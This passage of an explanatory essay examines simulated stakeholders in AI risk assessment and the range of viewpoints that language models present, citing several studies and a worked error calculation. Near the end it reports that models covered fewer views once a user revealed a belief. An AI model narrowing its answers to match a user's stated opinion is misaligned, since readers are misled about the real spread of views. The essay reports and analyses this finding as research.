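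Since one model plays all the stakeholders, they may share its blind spots, much as a group of similar models shares errors. Apparent disagreement between them is weak evidence of independence. Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, simulated eight or nine stakeholders for each of three AI products. At least two of them disagreed about 21 percent of the possible risks of a medical tool, 56 percent for a self-driving vehicle and 66 percent for a fraud detector. But suppose that nine stakeholders all agreed and that a random error reversed 5 percent of their judgements. The chance of at least one apparent disagreement about a given risk would be

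1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37 percent

so the disagreement about the medical tool could be mostly noise. Yadav and colleagues did not compare the simulated surgeons and patients with real ones.

Zhou and colleagues accept that simulated stakeholders can misrepresent real communities, especially marginalised ones. They recommend using simulated stakeholders only to prepare for sessions with real people. If a simulated parent raised an important risk, for instance, the organisers would have a reason to invite parents. Zhou and colleagues also warn companies not to submit the simulated results to regulators in place of real people's testimony.

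Both studies concern the risks of particular products, not catastrophe. A model playing a parent can draw on what many parents have written about children and technology. Nobody has lived through losing control of a superintelligence, so simulated stakeholders debating it might mostly repeat published scenarios. Simulated stakeholders could be more useful for identifying who else a hiring tool or hospital system might harm.

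### Using more than one answer

Consulting several models seems to help readers find more viewpoints, but mixing developers did little to broaden the range of papers cited. In the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the eight models together covered 69 percent of viewpoints, compared with 39 percent for a typical model. Some of that gain probably came from chance, because each viewpoint had eight opportunities to reach the required rating. Even with eight answers, almost a third of the viewpoints were still missing.

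The way people ask also affects the range of views they get. In tests described in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. Someone who first says that fears of extinction are exaggerated may therefore get a narrower answer than someone who just asks about the dangers of AI.

A reader could also imitate DIVERGE by hand, by asking which groups disagree about a danger and then looking for each group's own writing. This takes much longer than reading a chatbot's summary, and people are unlikely to do it unless they suspect the summary has left something out.
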